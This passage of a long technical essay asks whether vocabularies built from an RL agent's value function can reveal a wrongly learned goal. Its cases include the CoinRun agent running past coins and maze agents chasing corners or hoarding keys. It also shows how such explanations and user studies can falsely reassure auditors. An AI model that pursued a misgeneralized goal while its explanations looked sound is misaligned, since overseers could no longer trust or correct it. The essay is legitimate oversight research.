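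Shorter sequences shorten the description but reintroduce omissions. Sequences of up to three actions give 84 features and 217 groups, and any two states more than three steps from the goal look the same. In a separate crafting game, agents learned best with sequences of three actions and did worse with four, possibly because the extra distinctions required more data. The researchers call the abstraction "complex and hard to interpret".

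In some tasks, an abstraction can discard little. Lehnert and Littman trained a reward-predictive representation for a grid of 100 cells with a goal and a puddle. Accurate prediction required representing the agent's position as precisely as possible, and even compressing the 100 cells into 80 dimensions caused errors. The representation consisted of numerical vectors, which they had to cluster and plot on a map to see what information it had kept.

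A finer abstraction could also keep a distinction without providing a word for it. Nine yes-or-no concepts allow 512 combinations, enough in principle to tell 370 groups apart, but the concepts might be an arbitrary code. A person would still have to find short, meaningful descriptions and choose which to show. If that person ranks the descriptions by how much the features they describe change the agent's learned value, the description of a coin the agent is indifferent to will come last.

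## What do measured cases of wrongly learned goals show?

The agent in the coin-and-wall example is invented, but real agents have made the same kind of mistake. Langosco and colleagues produced it in four tasks, one in CoinRun and three in mazes, and saw it again when they retrained the agents with different random seeds. They measured the critic only in CoinRun, so any claim about what a value-derived vocabulary would contain in the mazes is inferred from the agents' behavior.

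### The critic and the coin

The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, seeing only the screen image. The layouts varied enough that it learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles. When the researchers moved the coin from the end to a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agent ran past it much less often in the test. Raising that percentage reduced the failures further.

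Even the agent that had never trained with a moved coin missed the coin at a lower rate than the one calculated for an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some influence on where the agent went.

The critic showed no such influence. The researchers averaged its value estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even at the end, where the estimates were much higher. So for this critic the coin is an ignored feature, at least on average. The coin could still raise the estimate on some screens and lower it equally on others, or have an effect too small to detect.

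Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's value estimate responds to a slight change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin, enemies and buzzsaws also stood out occasionally. Buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value, which made the direction of the effects hard to interpret, so the researchers considered only the size of the effects. They concluded that the wall seemed to affect the estimate more than the coin did, but that the coin might matter somewhat.

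The two measurements could lead to different vocabularies. A vocabulary that keeps only features whose presence changes the average value would leave out the coin, while one that keeps every feature highlighted on the attribution maps might include it. In that case, a reader would see "coin" in the explanation of an agent that runs past coins.

### A vocabulary that included the coin

*Understanding RL Vision* gives its CoinRun network 16 hand-written labels, including "coin" and "long left-facing wall". Coins usually raised the network's value estimate. The team that moved the coin also ran this published network in its altered levels. Like the team's own agent, the network ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, unless it hit the coin by accident.

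The vocabulary, built from ordinary levels, therefore named the intended goal even though the agent wasn't pursuing it. This is the same false reassurance as in the coin-and-wall example, but in a real network.

The team then repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins. Coins generally no longer raised the value estimate. When the team extracted a new set of patterns from these levels, none picked out coins independently of their surroundings. Several responded to coins together with other features, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. An auditor who saw only this second set would have had more reason to worry about the agent's goal.

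This check was informal and confounded. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the one the network trained on, so the network may have been reacting to other visual changes. The result also doesn't show whether the network had become worse at detecting coins or still detected them but gave them less weight.

### Cheese in the corner

In one of the mazes, the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more reliably, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

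Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese in a region five squares wide. They ran it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances in the maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for walking distance, which suggests the sight of nearby cheese attracts the agent.

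They also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected the agent's moves, they replaced the channels' activations with values recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

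So this agent is still attracted to cheese, even though it often pursues the wrong goal. If its critic resembles its behaviour, a value-derived vocabulary would probably contain both "near the corner" and "near the cheese". A reader who knows that corners earn nothing should worry about the first, but the second could be enough to reassure them. A yes-or-no concept with a single average effect also wouldn't show that the attraction depends on distance. However, Mini and colleagues studied the policy, not the critic, and the two can differ, as they did when the CoinRun agent ran straight through a permeable end wall.

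### A yellow gem or a red line

In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the reward's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). This is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished the two.

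Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the comparison between lines and gems had been uneven. The program shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents.

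Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers tested 100 agents with a green line instead, many chose the line. The training of these agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The explanation seems to be that the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green grid, but a yellow gem is clearly visible. An agent that relies on the green grid will therefore pick the gem, but not because it prefers colour to shape in the ordinary sense. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. On black backgrounds, the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted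 for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

Some agents also behaved unlike any of the others. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

A vocabulary of human concepts could miss the feature an agent relies on. For this maze, the candidates would presumably include "near something yellow" and "near a line", but nobody would think to add "bright in the green grid". The explanation would then probably use "yellow", and a reader would wrongly expect the agent to ignore a green line. The seed alone can change which grid an agent relies on, so an explanation of one agent may be wrong for another that was otherwise trained identically.

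### Keys and chests

In the last maze, the agent collects keys to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

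This is the hardest case for a value-derived vocabulary, because a correctly trained agent values keys too. Finding "key" in the vocabulary therefore doesn't show that the agent learned the wrong goal. The size of the key's effect on value might show it, but only in certain levels. In an invented example, suppose each chest is worth 10 and delay doesn't matter. The true value of a state is then 10 times the number of keys (held or still in the maze) or 10 times the number of unopened chests, whichever is smaller. Suppose also that the critic has learned to count only keys, at 10 each.

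| Level | True value | Learned value | Effect of one more key (true / learned) | Effect of one more chest (true / learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | 30 | 30 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | 30 | 60 | 0 / 10 | 10 / 0 |

In the training level, the faulty critic's values are exactly right. An extra key is worth 10 there, so even the size of the effect doesn't reveal the fault. A perfect agent would also gain nothing from an extra chest, because it would have no key to open it. An auditor who checked whether the agent cared about extra chests in training levels could therefore wrongly flag a perfect agent. In the test level, "key" is a spurious concept and "chest" is an ignored feature, so an auditor would have to measure the effects in levels with surplus keys. Langosco and colleagues did not report the critic's values for this task, so it is unknown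 whether the real critic resembles this one.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ran this kind of measurement on a different agent, which played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Mining a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond and edited each to make versions with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only one of them, or neither, keeping everything else the same. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases. A similar test with keys and chests could show whether a key raises a critic's value estimate only when there is a chest left to open.

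But their results also show that a tool can affect value for more than one reason. Crafter gives most rewards only once, so less reward remains as an episode goes on, and this critic seems to estimate progress partly from what the agent is carrying. The researchers swapped the inventories between an early and a late state in each of 10,000 episodes. In 89.1% of episodes, the late inventory lowered the value of both states. For example, when stone is in view, the critic typically gives a lower value if the agent has a wood pickaxe than if it doesn't, even though the agent needs that pickaxe to collect stone. A key's total effect on value could likewise combine its use in opening a chest with what it indicates about the agent's progress.

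Small effects aren't necessarily safe, either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task with an intermediate state and a final goal, and a faulty reward function that also rewards the intermediate state. Staying there earns, on average, only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the final goal. It can still be the better choice under that reward function, because going for the final goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. The fault is in the reward, not in how the agent generalized, but a critic that slightly overvalued keys could presumably cause a similar problem.

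### What each vocabulary would probably contain

The table below applies the same reasoning to all four tasks, assuming that each critic assigns high value to what its agent pursues and that the list of candidates includes every feature named. All the entries are inferences, although the CoinRun row is based on a measured critic. "Altered levels" are levels where the features no longer occur together.

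| Task | Named, from training levels | Named, from altered levels | Omitted, from altered levels | Would a reader be alarmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | "end wall", "coin" or both | "end wall" | "coin" | yes, but only by the altered levels |
| Cheese in the corner | "corner", "cheese" or both | "corner", perhaps "cheese" | perhaps nothing | by "corner", unless "cheese" reassures them |
| Yellow line | "yellow", "line" or both | "yellow" | "line" | probably not, because the goal was yellow |
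| Keys and chests | "key", perhaps "chest" | "key" | perhaps "chest" | probably not, because good agents value keys |

Whether readers become alarmed seems to depend more on how odd the words in the vocabulary look than on which words are missing. They would question "end wall" because an agent isn't meant to pursue walls. "Yellow" and "key" look like parts of the intended task, so to see a problem, readers would have to notice that "line" or "chest" was missing.

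### What has changed since 2022

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied APG Gen, Decision-Relevant Selection or a similar method to an agent known to have a misgeneralized goal. The informal check in CoinRun is the closest attempt. Naderi and colleagues measured a critic in detail but tested their agent in the same kind of world it had trained in. Most newer work on misgeneralization measures behaviour.

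That work has made the 2% result in CoinRun look less general. Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, and the versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* needed about 10%. Agents also improved gradually, handling cheese in more of the maze as the share of levels with cheese outside the corner rose. Between the two extremes there are presumably many agents that, like the one Mini and colleagues studied, pursue the right goal in some places and the wrong one in others. Their vocabularies could well include a word for the right goal.

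As a remedy, the same paper tested training more often on levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible. In the corner maze, every version of this method produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1% of the available levels had the cheese outside the corner. In keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had achieved so far, and the agent was unlikely to do well by chance in levels with few chests.

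Brown and Young studied what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then another. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then let each choose between every pair of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the 2022 result. Brown and Young attribute the reversal to their use of a convolutional network, but Langosco and colleagues used one too, so the network type alone can't explain it.

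More importantly for an auditor, agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second, even when those features were irrelevant to it. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. The order of training can therefore leave an agent both valuing an irrelevant feature and nearly ignoring a relevant one. A vocabulary built from recordings of the second stage would probably miss the leftover preference, because those recordings don't contain the objects from the first stage.

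## Does the value function show what the agent is pursuing?

If we read a value-derived vocabulary as a description of the agent's goal, we assume that the agent acts to reach the situations its value function scores highly. That can be false in an agent with a separate actor and critic. Even when it is true, a high value doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the situation itself or something that follows from it.

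### The actor can walk away from what the critic values

To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or only moving right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. An actor seeking the highest-valued position would have stopped there or come back after passing through, but the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

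A vocabulary built from this critic would include "next to the wall", and a reader would expect the agent to stay there. The reader would be mistaking the critic's goal for that of the actor, which chooses the actions. The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that a difference between the actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. If that happened, the vocabulary would include "coin" and describe the critic accurately, but the agent would run past coins.

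The actor's behavior and the critic's estimates can diverge because of how the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses the critic. During training, PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic had estimated. After training, the actor picks actions without using the critic. The critic's high estimate at the wall predicts that a reward is about to arrive, and in the altered levels that prediction is wrong.

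The actor and the critic also need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and has to stop early if it accepts a defective part. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and delay doesn't matter:

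| Current part | Parts left | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | accept | 3 |
| defective | 3 | reject | 3 |
| good | 1 | accept | 1 |
| defective | 1 | reject | 1 |

The value depends only on how many parts are left, while the best action depends only on whether the part is defective. A vocabulary built from value alone would therefore have no word for a defect, the one thing the agent is there to find. An agent that saw only the critic's groups would do best to reject every part, since that at least keeps the line running.

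Garcin and colleagues found a similar division in PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared most of a network with agents that had two separate networks. Compared with the shared features, the separate critic's features carried 48% less information about the action the agent had just taken and 35% more about which training level it was in. The separate actor's features carried 23% more information about the action and 20% less about the level. A vocabulary taken from the critic could therefore include quirks of particular levels that hardly affect what the agent does. The split wasn't complete, because both sets of separate features carried more information about value than the shared ones did.

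Having the actor and critic share a network doesn't remove the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two may work best with different features and interfere with each other.

The value function more plausibly represents the goal in some other designs. An agent that simply takes the action with the highest Q-value has no separate actor whose choices could differ from those its value function favors. The essay *Reward Function Design* argues that actor-critic agents capable of complex planning generally judge plans using the learned value function. Its example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned estimate of the plan is bad, even though taking the drug would be rewarding. A critic-based vocabulary should be more informative about an agent that judges plans this way than about the CoinRun agent, which reacts to each screen without comparing plans.

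### Valued for itself, or for what comes next?

Suppose a character stands next to a key, with a locked door just beyond it. The discount factor γ is 0.9. One agent has learned to expect a reward of 10 for opening the door and nothing for the key. Another has learned to expect 9 for the key and nothing for the door.

| Situation | Value if the door is the goal | Value if the key is the goal |
|---|---|---|
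| next to the key | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| holding the key, next to the door | 10 | 0 |

Both agents give the first situation a value of 9, so "next to a key" would look equally important in either vocabulary, even though the key is an end for one agent and a means for the other. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, an essay proposing a change to how agents store value, argues that value functions "add essentially nothing" to interpretability, partly because final goals and the steps towards them all show up as higher or lower value.

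However, someone who has the whole value function and knows how the environment works can calculate the reward the agent expects right now by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the present one. For picking up the key, this is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the first agent and 9 − 0.9 × 0 = 9 for the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that, given the environment and the policy, Q determines the reward, except for how the reward for an action is divided among the states that the action might lead to.

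The theorem assumes exact values, though. If each estimate could be off by 0.5, the difference could be off by 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and small errors would look like small rewards scattered across the level. Even with exact values, a reader couldn't do this calculation from a short list of concepts, because the list doesn't contain the numbers.

People who design rewards face the same confusion. A common way to learn a reward function is to show someone two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The algorithm treats the preferred clip as the one with more reward. But people also consider where a clip leaves the agent, so someone who cares only about opening doors will still prefer a clip that ends with the agent holding the key.

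*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* works out the consequence. Suppose both clips start in the same state, last one step, and end in states s₁ and s₂. The reward for the shared starting state cancels, so the person's choice depends on V(s₁) − V(s₂). The algorithm models the same choice as depending on the difference in learned reward, r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂). With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the two differences must match. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, so it rewards every useful step as if it were a goal. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

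In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Its vocabulary would presumably include "on the ladder", but so would the vocabulary of an agent heading for the key.

*Multi-dimensional rewards* proposes keeping a separate value estimate for each component of the reward and adding them up only when the agent compares options. If keys and doors were separate components, the first agent's value of 9 would appear as 0 from keys and 9 from doors. The essay estimates the overhead at a few percent. But the components come from the designers' reward, and CoinRun's reward has only one, coins. A critic that gives a value of 10 next to a bare wall would record it as 10 from coins, which correctly identifies the reward it predicts but doesn't show that the wall produces the prediction.

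### Two futures with the same value

An auditor might also want to know what an agent expected to happen when it chose an action. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that value estimates can't show this in general. Their proof uses a two-move game with no discounting. The first move, up or down, earns nothing and leads to the upper or lower room. In the upper room, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. In the lower room, these rewards are reversed. The best routes are up then up and down then down. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, so an auditor can't tell from these values which route the agent expected to take.

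This result applies only when several policies are equally good, and it concerns only what can be worked out from values alone. Someone with the trained agent and a simulator can also run the game and watch. Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows what the agent would do now, which may not match the experience its values came from. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play, and it overestimated the chance of going bust, so it stopped taking cards too early. Simulated hands would not have revealed that cause.

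The result is also compatible with the theorem that Q and the environment almost determine the reward. Both routes in the two-move game lead to a reward of 2, but Q does not show which one the agent will take. The reward usually matters more than the route for finding a wrong goal.

Their remedy is to record more during training. Alongside each Q-value, the program keeps a "belief map", H, which holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every combination of state and action. It is close to the successor features described earlier, with each combination counted as its own outcome. The program updates both in the same way, with a learning rate α:

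Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

H ← H + α(1ₛₐ + γH′ − H)

Here Q′ and H′ are the values of Q and H for the next state and its best action, and 1ₛₐ adds one visit to the current state-action pair. If Q and H both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit count in H by its reward and summing the results always gives Q. This is true at the start because both are zero, and it stays true because each update mixes old and new information in the same proportions for both.

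The belief maps need much more storage than Q. On the ring of four squares, with three actions per square, Q has 12 entries and the maps have 144. The proof covers only agents that store their values in a table. A neural network starts from random weights, so the first step of the proof fails, although Yau and colleagues found that the maps were still informative for small networks. In a taxi task, maps from a table-based agent showed that driving east and driving south led to two different routes. The researchers call the routes equally good, but the agent's Q-values for the two actions were 7.71 and 7.08.

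A guarantee that holds only for tables is seriously limited for studying goal misgeneralization. A table with a separate entry for every state can't generalize from one state to another, so a familiar wall can't lead it to assign a high value to an unfamiliar screen. A belief map also reflects training, when the coin and the wall were together, so the future it records contains both. Yau and colleagues suggest handling larger problems by recording visits to concepts instead of states, but the record would then include only concepts that somebody had listed.

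### Splitting value by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes temporal reward decomposition, a method that works with larger networks. The network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action instead of a single Q-value. The first N are the discounted rewards it predicts for each of the next N steps, and the last is the predicted total for all later steps.

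In their example, a drone can fly down past four coins worth 1 each or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the predictions are:

| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The two Q-values are close, although the futures behind them are very different. The parts add up to Q because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But the parts can't be recovered from Q, since countless series of rewards add up to 3.26, so the network has to learn each part separately. It learns the first part from the reward that actually arrives, and each later part from γ times the preceding part in the next state's prediction. When the researchers trained a network only on the total, the parts came out wrong.

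An existing agent can learn to predict its future rewards with some retraining. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for three Atari games. The new versions scored slightly higher than the originals, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout, but ran about 10% fewer steps per second. In Breakout, they predicted a reward about every 15 steps, which makes sense because the agent has to wait for the ball to come back. An auditor should still be careful, because the retrained network is a new agent that learned partly by imitating the old one. The researchers compared the two on ordinary games, which doesn't show whether the new agent makes the old one's mistakes in unfamiliar levels.

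In the key-and-door example, the method distinguishes the two agents because, next to the key, one predicts 0 now and 9 afterwards, and the other predicts 9 now and 0 afterwards. It doesn't distinguish the two routes in the game of Yau and colleagues, because the prediction for both is 0 now and 2 afterwards. The table compares the method with the other ways of splitting value.

| Ambiguity | Split by reward component | Split by time | Belief map |
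|---|---|---|---|
| Is the key an end or a means? | resolved if keys and doors have separate rewards | resolved | resolved with the help of the reward function |
| Which of two equally good routes? | remains if both lead to the same kind of reward | remains if the rewards arrive at the same time | resolved |
| Coin or wall, when they are always together? | remains | remains | remains |

The last row matters most for CoinRun, where timing could help show whether the critic is responding to the coin or the wall once the two are apart. If the coin is three steps away and the wall is ten, a critic that predicts a reward at step ten is presumably responding to the wall. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) also tested whether people can identify an agent's goal from such predictions.

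### Building the vocabulary from the policy

Since the actor chooses the actions, an alternative is to ignore the critic and group states by what the agent does. On the assembly line this gives the right word, "defective". It would work less well in CoinRun, because grouping by action reveals little about a goal that calls for the same action almost everywhere. The agent moves right on both sides of the permeable wall, so the vocabulary would correctly leave out the wall, but it probably wouldn't include a word for the goal either. The agent changes what it does mainly at obstacles, so the words would be things like "gap ahead" and "enemy ahead".

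A policy also reveals less about rewards than Q does. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, an optimal policy that takes every optimal action some of the time determines the reward only up to changes that leave the same actions optimal. If an agent only ever had to choose between a coin and a gem at the same distance, it could behave the same way whether it valued them at 10 and 1 or at 2 and 1. An auditor couldn't tell from those choices how much risk the agent would accept for a coin.

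If the actor chooses with some randomness, its probabilities contain a little more. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from a standard result for an idealised agent that balances reward against randomness:

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and τ sets how random the agent's choices are. V(s) cancels when we compare two actions in the same state. If the agent picks one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, their Q-values differ by about τ. This difference shows how much worse one action is than the other, but not how good the situation is overall. Real actors may also fit the formula poorly.

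Using both the actor and the critic, as APG Gen does, can reveal errors that neither would reveal alone. In a level with a permeable wall, an APG Gen graph could show the agent moving right, from a high-value group to a lower-value one, without collecting any reward. If the critic were accurate, this wouldn't keep happening, because a state's value should equal, on average, the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next state. A reader who spotted the drop would know that the critic was wrong about the wall and that the actor wasn't trying to stay there.

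### Agents trained without a critic

Many language models are trained without a critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says the open-source community "largely abandoned critics" after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without one. The usual replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. In the simplest version, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and applies the result equally to every token, or piece of text, in that response. It never estimates the value of a half-finished response, so there are no learned values from which to build a vocabulary.

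Critics may be coming back into use because they make better use of expensive training runs. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on long command-line tasks, training with a critic needed an estimated 91 hours of processor time to match what GRPO achieved in 342. With much larger batches of training data, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO was 18–29% cheaper. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trains a critic in the ordinary way, freezes it, and uses its adjusted estimate as the only reward for the rest of training. A vocabulary built from that critic would describe what the later training rewards, though the model could still misgeneralize from that reward.

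These critics have their own problems as a source of concepts. Wei and colleagues gave their critic information hidden from the model, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem, so its values could depend on distinctions that the model can't make.

Another problem is that the estimates may hardly change in the course of a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a model partway through its answers to mathematics problems and had it finish each one many times. Its real chance of success often jumped or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat. Part of the reason is that the critic's training target at every token is the same final reward, R. If vₜ is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average estimate over the response, then

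average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within a response. Training the critic on three widely spaced tokens per response reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on how far through the response the error was measured. If the critic's estimates barely change within a response, a method like APG Gen would give low importance to almost everything that happens there. A concept could then be missing from the vocabulary because the critic was poor, even if the model responded strongly to that concept.

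Xu and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate value from a language model's internal activity. They found that less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Switching off the top 1% in one layer at a time cut a model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random units made almost no difference. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

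Such a probe could supply values for a model that never had a critic, but researchers choose the reward it learns to predict. If they train it on correct answers, it will pick out whatever accompanies them. A vocabulary built from it could then look reassuring even if the model was pursuing something else that happened to accompany correct answers in training.

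## Can people read a wrong goal from an explanation?

Even if a vocabulary contains evidence of a wrong goal, a person still has to notice it, and few researchers have tested whether people can. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included user studies. The paper's experiment comes closest to this question because participants had to name the goal an agent was pursuing.

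### Four goals in one game

Four agents learned to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward. The first earned 1 for every dot it ate. The second earned 1 for every energy pill or blue ghost it ate. The third earned 0.5 for every step it stayed alive. The fourth lost 0.5 for every step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

In each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked that agent's goal from the list of four. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

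| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | a sentence describing what the agent would do next | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | the screen, with the parts that most influenced the next action highlighted | 22.5% |

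The chart of expected rewards comes from temporal reward decomposition, which splits a value estimate by time. Participants' overall score with this chart depends mostly on the agent that was trying to die. They identified that goal 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it, yet about half of the answers were wrong. To tell the other three apart, participants had to connect the size and frequency of the rewards to each goal. For example, survival gives a steady reward of 0.5, while energy pills give 1 at long intervals.

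The minus sign wouldn't help with an agent like the one in CoinRun, which expects a positive reward whether it is pursuing the coin or the wall. The timing of that reward could still help when the coin and the wall are in different places, but a reader would have to compare the chart with the agent's distance to each object. Participants were bad at this kind of reasoning in Ms. Pacman.

The videos worked best, but they have a different weakness. They come from the agent's training, so for CoinRun they would probably show the agent collecting the coin.

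People also seem to prefer sensible goals. With the next-action descriptions, they recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, and only about a third of those answers were right. The researchers suspect that participants would rather believe an agent was surviving or eating dots than trying to die, although they say this needs more research. If so, the same preference would help hide a misaligned goal, because people would tend to read the agent's explanation as describing the goal they expected.

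A test with language models had a similar result. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), participants read sample responses and chose the objective behind them from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time when the researchers' method had picked the samples, and 25.5% when the samples were random.

### An agent that can't see its own ship

The most encouraging result involves a fault similar to ignoring a feature. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. One agent was normal, and the other couldn't see its own ship because the researchers masked that part of the screen. With extra training, the second agent scored about as well as the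 normal one, and people couldn't tell the two apart by watching them play.

The explanations were counterfactual images, which were real screens changed slightly to try to make the agent choose a different action. Sixty participants first watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunction, and asked which agent it was and which of four things it couldn't see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Participants then studied ten screens from each agent with explanations and answered again. Half saw generated images, and the other half saw the closest real screen on which the agent had acted differently.

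| | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Exact fault, before | Exact fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Closest real screens | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

Random guessing would get both the agent and the object right 12.5% of the time, so the real screens hardly helped people find the exact fault. The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. Real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, sometimes including the ship's position, and these differences hid the fault.

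The ship's position fits the definition of an ignored feature fairly well. It affects the true value, because a falling bullet is dangerous only if the ship is underneath it, and the agent's estimates can't respond to it directly, though the agent might infer something from where its own shots appear. But the flaw was in what the agent could see, not in its goal. It was still trying to score points, whereas the CoinRun agent could see the coin and ran past it. The images also explained the agent's choice of action, not its value estimates.

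Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) suggest in *GANterfactual-RL* that people found the fault because the flawed agent's ship never moved in the generated images, while the aliens and other objects changed from one version to the next. The images still showed the ship, so people could see that it stayed still. A vocabulary chosen by learned value leaves out features the agent ignores, so a reader doesn't see them at all.

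Participants had help beyond the images, though. For each of the 20 screens, they ticked which of the four objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. Before they gave their final answers, a chart showed them how often they had ticked each object for each agent. An ignored object therefore appeared as a short bar, and several participants said the chart had influenced them most. The people who failed to notice a missing situation in Huang and colleagues' Pong summaries had no such checklist.

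The same method probably would not expose the CoinRun agent's wrong goal. The program that generates the images learns from recordings of the agent's play. If every recording shows the coin beside the wall, the program will probably learn to draw them together, so the coin will appear to change whenever the wall does.

The images were also less accurate than one would expect from the detection rates. When Huber and colleagues fed the images back to the two Space Invaders agents, the agents chose the intended action only 17% to 18% of the time.

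### From spotting a fault to recognising a goal

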